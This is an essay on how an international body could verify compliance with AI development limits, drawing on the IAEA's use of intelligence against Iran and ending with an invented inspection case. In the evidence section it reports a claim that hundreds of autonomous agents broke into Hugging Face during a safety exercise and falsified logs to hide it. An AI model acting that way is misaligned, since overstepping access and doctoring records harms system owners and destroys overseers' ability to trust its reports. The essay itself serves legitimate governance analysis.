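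The draft relies heavily on national intelligence. Article X describes the parties' own information gathering as "a key source of information", and the technical body must be ready to receive it. Parties must not interfere with each other's satellites and similar technical means, or deliberately hide activities from them. Scher and colleagues decided against giving the technical body its own spies, which they thought would be unprecedented, and unnecessary because states already have strong reasons to watch each other.

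The draft gives whistleblowers more protection than the nuclear treaties do. It forbids retaliation against them, voids contracts that would silence them, and offers them and their families asylum.

A party can also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site if there is credible information about dangerous AI work. Once the Executive Council approves by consensus, the accused state has 24 hours to open the site. Officials may watch the site and inspect departing vehicles in the meantime. Both the accused state and the requesting state must approve the inspectors. No state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. For ordinary questions, the draft allows 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it.

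These rules would cause trouble if either the United States or China accused the other. Article X makes no exception to the consensus rule for a council member under suspicion, so the accused country could veto its own inspection. The technical body also "does not filter or withhold information" from either country, so it would have to give China any American intelligence about China that it received. China would then see the evidence against it, which Iran mostly did not, but the United States would probably send very little as a result.

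*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. But they expect that states could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

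They are fairly cautious about intelligence. States have long used it to check agreements, and it can work without the accused state's cooperation, but they consider it more adversarial than the other layers, harder for third parties to verify, and of unclear effectiveness. They suggest that a country with a weak intelligence service could rely on the rivalry between stronger powers, trusting the United States and China to watch each other out of self-interest. This is a good argument about detection, since rivals have strong reasons to look for violations, but it is weaker on honesty because they also have reasons to make false accusations.

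To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues propose that AI staff regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors. If all visits are the same length, an employer can't tell who reported something. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) rate both whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as highly feasible within a year. Large projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But they warn that a violator could use a small, vetted team, and that automation may shrink teams anyway.

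### How AI evidence differs from nuclear evidence

The table compares the evidence in the Iranian case with its nearest AI equivalents. The comparison is the author's own.

| Evidence in the Iranian case | Nearest AI evidence | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium particles | Heat and power use | These end when the machines stop, unless someone recorded them |
| Buildings and a test chamber | Data centres, substations, cooling equipment | Large sites are visible from space, but a small cluster fits in an ordinary building |
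| Purchases of equipment | Sales records for chips | A few companies make most of the chips, but smuggled ones drop out of the records |
| Letters and drawings | Messages, code, logs of training runs | Copies are perfect, and so are careful alterations |
| Weapon designs from a smuggling network | Model weights | Inspectors can run them and see what they do |

Companies hold most of this evidence, and any files in it are easy to copy, move or invent. Baker and colleagues say that chips and electricity have a relatively large physical footprint, while data and algorithms have a small one. A spy who breaks into a company's network to copy a training log may also be able to change it. A log can also be false when no person meant to deceive. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and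 tried to hide this by falsifying logs.

AI also weakens the IAEA's main argument against the charge of forgery, which was that the file was large and complex. A language model can now write a thousand pages of plausible office letters quickly and cheaply, so an AI body should give very little weight to a file's length.

Model weights are harder to fake than documents. Anyone can write a report about a training run, but somebody has to train or steal a very capable model to produce its weights. Experts can therefore confirm that the model is real by running the weights, but this doesn't show who trained it or where. A state with its own large AI industry could train a model and attribute it to a rival.

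Several physical checks could do for AI what the uranium samples of 2019 and 2020 did in Iran. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, compare their serial numbers with the makers' records, and check whether the electrical supply and cooling equipment could support the alleged cluster. They can also ask for the code and data behind a declared run and repeat part of it. Baker and colleagues conclude that inspectors could reproduce a model's outputs exactly if they fixed the sources of variation, such as random numbers and rounding.

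A large secret run could be over before the Executive Council had met to discuss it. According to Scher and colleagues' figures, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach the draft's limit in about 1.2 days, and 100 of them would take 117 days. The heat from the chips would be gone within hours, whereas uranium can stay in dust for years. The closest AI equivalent of a soil sample is therefore a record made before the accusation by someone the accused does not control, such as an archived satellite image or the reading of a sealed meter.

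Privacy rules could lead to the deletion of such records. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies might keep sensitive data for inspectors for only a few days. That would protect medical records and trade secrets, but it could also erase evidence that a later investigation needed, much as Iran's renovation did at Parchin. Keeping a hash of each deleted file for much longer would partly solve this. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could use the hash to check whether a copy that turned up later matched the original, though they could not use it to restore the deleted data.

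### Whether to use intelligence at all

The case against using intelligence is stronger for AI than it was for Iran. The evidence is easier to fake, and the states with the best intelligence services include the two main competitors in the industry. If one of them accuses the other's leading company, an inspection may expose trade secrets or delay a product even if inspectors find nothing. The states that supplied intelligence on Iran had strong political motives, but they were not competing with Iran for customers.

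An AI body could instead rely on monitored chips, sales records, interviews and people who come to it directly. Its staff can question a direct witness, which is a large advantage over a file from a foreign service. No one at the IAEA is known to have questioned the Iranian who brought out the laptop documents. Direct witnesses can lie too, and Baker and colleagues point out that rewards may attract false allegations. They propose paying only when someone else can confirm the claim.

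These methods work best on projects that a state has declared, and less well on sites like Natanz, which Iran began building in secret. Baker and colleagues treat inspections for undeclared clusters as a supplement, since inspectors first need a reason to suspect a site and may miss one that is underwater or otherwise well hidden. They also note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies.

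Electricity companies, chip distributors and unhappy engineers, as well as intelligence services, might reveal a hidden project. But a government that is careful about the first three will still have trouble hiding from a service that intercepts its communications. A body that refused such information would therefore give the most careful violators the best chance of escaping detection. In the author's view, an AI body should readily accept intelligence as a reason to investigate, but be much more reluctant to base a finding on it.

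### Procedures and their costs

The following procedures are the author's inferences from the Iranian case. All of them would probably cost the body some intelligence.

Before the body accepts a file, it and the supplying state should agree what the accused may read and copy, because in 2008 the Agency had to question Iran about documents that it was not authorised to copy for Iran. This procedure would probably lose the most intelligence, since a government would face the disclosure dilemma while it could still refuse to share the file, and a service with one informant inside a laboratory might well refuse. The body could recover some of that intelligence by letting suppliers send material as a lead only, which staff could use to decide where to look but could not cite in a finding.

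In 2011 the Agency cited information from more than ten states but never said how many original sources they had. States that supply intelligence to an AI body should therefore tell a few of its vetted staff which reports share an informant, without naming the informant. Until a supplier shows otherwise, the body should assume that matching reports have one origin, because three independent reports can make a claim probable when three copies of the same report would leave it doubtful. Intelligence services will resist disclosing this information, and some will be unable to. Scher and colleagues note that intelligence-sharing arrangements commonly forbid passing material on without the originator's permission. Because the body would assume a single origin whenever suppliers didn't show otherwise, it would undervalue some reports that were independent.

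The same staff should ask whether the supplier has planted anything in the accused state's systems, as the CIA tried to do in Operation Merlin. The question would matter even more under Scher and colleagues' draft, which allows cyber operations to sabotage forbidden AI work, because sabotage can leave foreign files on computers that inspectors later search. An intelligence service would rarely give a complete answer, but a false one would at least risk its reputation.

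Experts from states that did not supply the evidence should judge what it shows, as they did for the missile payload in the Iranian file. Such experts would be harder to find for AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and many of the best-known companies are American or Chinese. Excluding both nationalities from a dispute between the two countries would remove a large part of the world's expertise. For interviews, Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries. Every additional reader also makes a leak more likely, and states that supply intelligence will take that into account.

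Grading each claim separately would avoid a repeat of 2011, when the Agency applied a single judgment, "overall, credible", to twelve areas. But a low grade shows the accused where the evidence is weak, and perhaps what the informant could not see. A government whose material keeps getting low grades may also stop sending it, though that would be a loss only if the material was better than its grades.

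An AI body should make its corrections as public as its original claims and explain what went wrong. The IAEA later said that the "Marivan" experiment took place outside the Marivan region, but it did not explain its mistake. Iran quoted that correction misleadingly, and other accused states would do the same. If an explanation might reveal the source, the body could publish the correction and keep part of the reason confidential. Intelligence suppliers may dislike seeing their errors in print, but a body that hides errors will lose the support of the states that have to vote on its findings.

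An AI body should need much weaker evidence to open an inquiry than to declare a breach, because at Parchin the earthworks justified suspicion but could not show what had happened in the building. Scher and colleagues' draft sets the two standards too close to each other. It requires "credible information" for a challenge inspection and allows "credible evidence" to justify a military strike on AI hardware, though only as a last resort. Governments would probably use the same intelligence file to argue for both.

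Baker and colleagues suggest several responses to ambiguous findings, from requesting clarification to temporarily shutting down the accused state's clusters. Most would provide more information or prevent immediate harm. They also suggest partial penalties, which seem unwise if the evidence came from a rival, because the rival could then bring about a penalty with a forgery just convincing enough to make the findings ambiguous.

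A high standard of proof would let some guilty states escape by destroying evidence. Baker and colleagues mention that an agreement could define refusing to cooperate as a procedural violation. It could also make it a violation to clear a site after an inspection request, and punish that without treating it as proof of a training run. Some suppliers would still lose interest in a body that took their intelligence but declined to convict.

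States should settle these rules before anyone is accused, while nobody knows whom the rules will favour. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends starting with an incomplete verification system that is easy to improve when opportunities arise. Rules for handling evidence could be part of that first system because they need no new hardware.

### An invented case

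Suppose an agreement has the same limits as Scher and colleagues' draft, and one state gives the AI body 400 pages of files about another. The details of this case are invented, except for the figures credited to Scher and colleagues. According to the files, a company trained a model for 30 days in March and April on 8,000 chips equivalent to H100s, in a building that the accused state lists as a refrigerated warehouse. The files include a purchase order, messages between engineers, training logs and a copy of the model's weights.

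The state that supplies the files tells the body that everything in them came from one informant. It allows the body to show the accused the purchase order, the address and the dates, but not the messages, which could identify the informant. Staff compute a hash of every file so that they can detect later changes, but they can't use the hashes to detect changes made before the files arrived. A second state then reports the same training run. When staff ask, it admits that it heard the story from the first state, so they record one origin for both reports.

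**Authentication.** Experts from two other states check whether the numbers fit together, as outsiders did with the leaked Iranian graph. Scher and colleagues' figures imply about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip, so the run would have used:

8,000 × 10¹⁵ × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is about 20 times the limit. It matches the total in the logs, but this is only weak evidence, because a careful forger would have done the same multiplication. The experts also run the weights and find a capable model unlike any they know. Somebody must have trained it, but that could have been the supplier, which has enough chips to do so.

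The purchase order is easier to check. A distributor in a third country confirms that it sold 8,000 such chips to the company named in the order. The distributor does not depend on the supplier, so this is the first real corroboration.

Before telling the accused anything, staff buy archived thermal images of the building from an outside company. The images show that the roof was much warmer in March than in February or May. The company took them months before the accusation, so neither side could have arranged them to support its case.

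The body sends the accused state its questions and its request for access together, because a state that receives the questions first has time to clear the warehouse. Staff show the state the purchase order for the chips and explain which other material they are withholding and why. The state replies that the chips never arrived and that the warehouse stored other goods.

**The site check.** Inspectors enter 24 hours later and find an empty hall. It has new cooling equipment and an electrical supply far larger than a fish warehouse needs. At 700 watts per chip, the figure that Scher and colleagues give for an H100, the chips alone would have drawn:

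8,000 × 0.7 kW = 5.6 MW.

The local electricity company's records show that the building's power use rose from 1 MW to 10 MW for 30 days, an increase large enough to cover the servers and cooling as well. The accused state owns the company, which makes the records more convincing because the company had no reason to invent figures that hurt its owner. The state now says that its air force used the hall for weather forecasting and that the details are secret.

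**The finding.** The body grades each claim separately as very likely, likely, less likely or unlikely.

| Claim | Support from the files | Support from elsewhere | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large computing cluster ran in the building | Logs and messages | Thermal images, electricity records, cooling equipment, the accused's second answer | Very likely |
| It had about 8,000 AI chips | Purchase order | The distributor's records; the power use fits | Likely |
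| It trained a model beyond the limit | Logs and weights | None that separates training from other heavy computing | Likely |
| The government ordered the run | One unsigned message | None | No grade |

The third grade is debatable. The files were right about the building, the chips and the dates, which makes the rest of their contents more believable. But an intelligence service with an informant in the building could have got those details right and still invented the training run.

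The body therefore reports that the state very likely operated an undeclared cluster far above the permitted size, in breach of its duty to place such clusters under monitoring. It reports separately that the cluster likely exceeded the training limit, but says that this claim depends on one informant and that it has not established a breach. It asks the air force to show its weather program to inspectors, who could repeat part of the work on similar chips. This could clear the state if it really had been forecasting the weather.

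The duty to declare clusters is important because inspectors can physically check compliance with it, as they could check for undeclared uranium in Iran. If an AI agreement banned only certain training runs, its inspectors would be left arguing about what the logs show. Banning hidden clusters as well would give them something they could measure.

The same check could have cleared the accused. If the inspectors had found an old 1 MW power supply, no larger cooling system and no sign of generators, 8,000 chips could not have run there, and the files would have been wrong about at least the location. The body should then say so publicly, lower its grades for everything else from that informant, and ask the supplier how the informant came to name the building.
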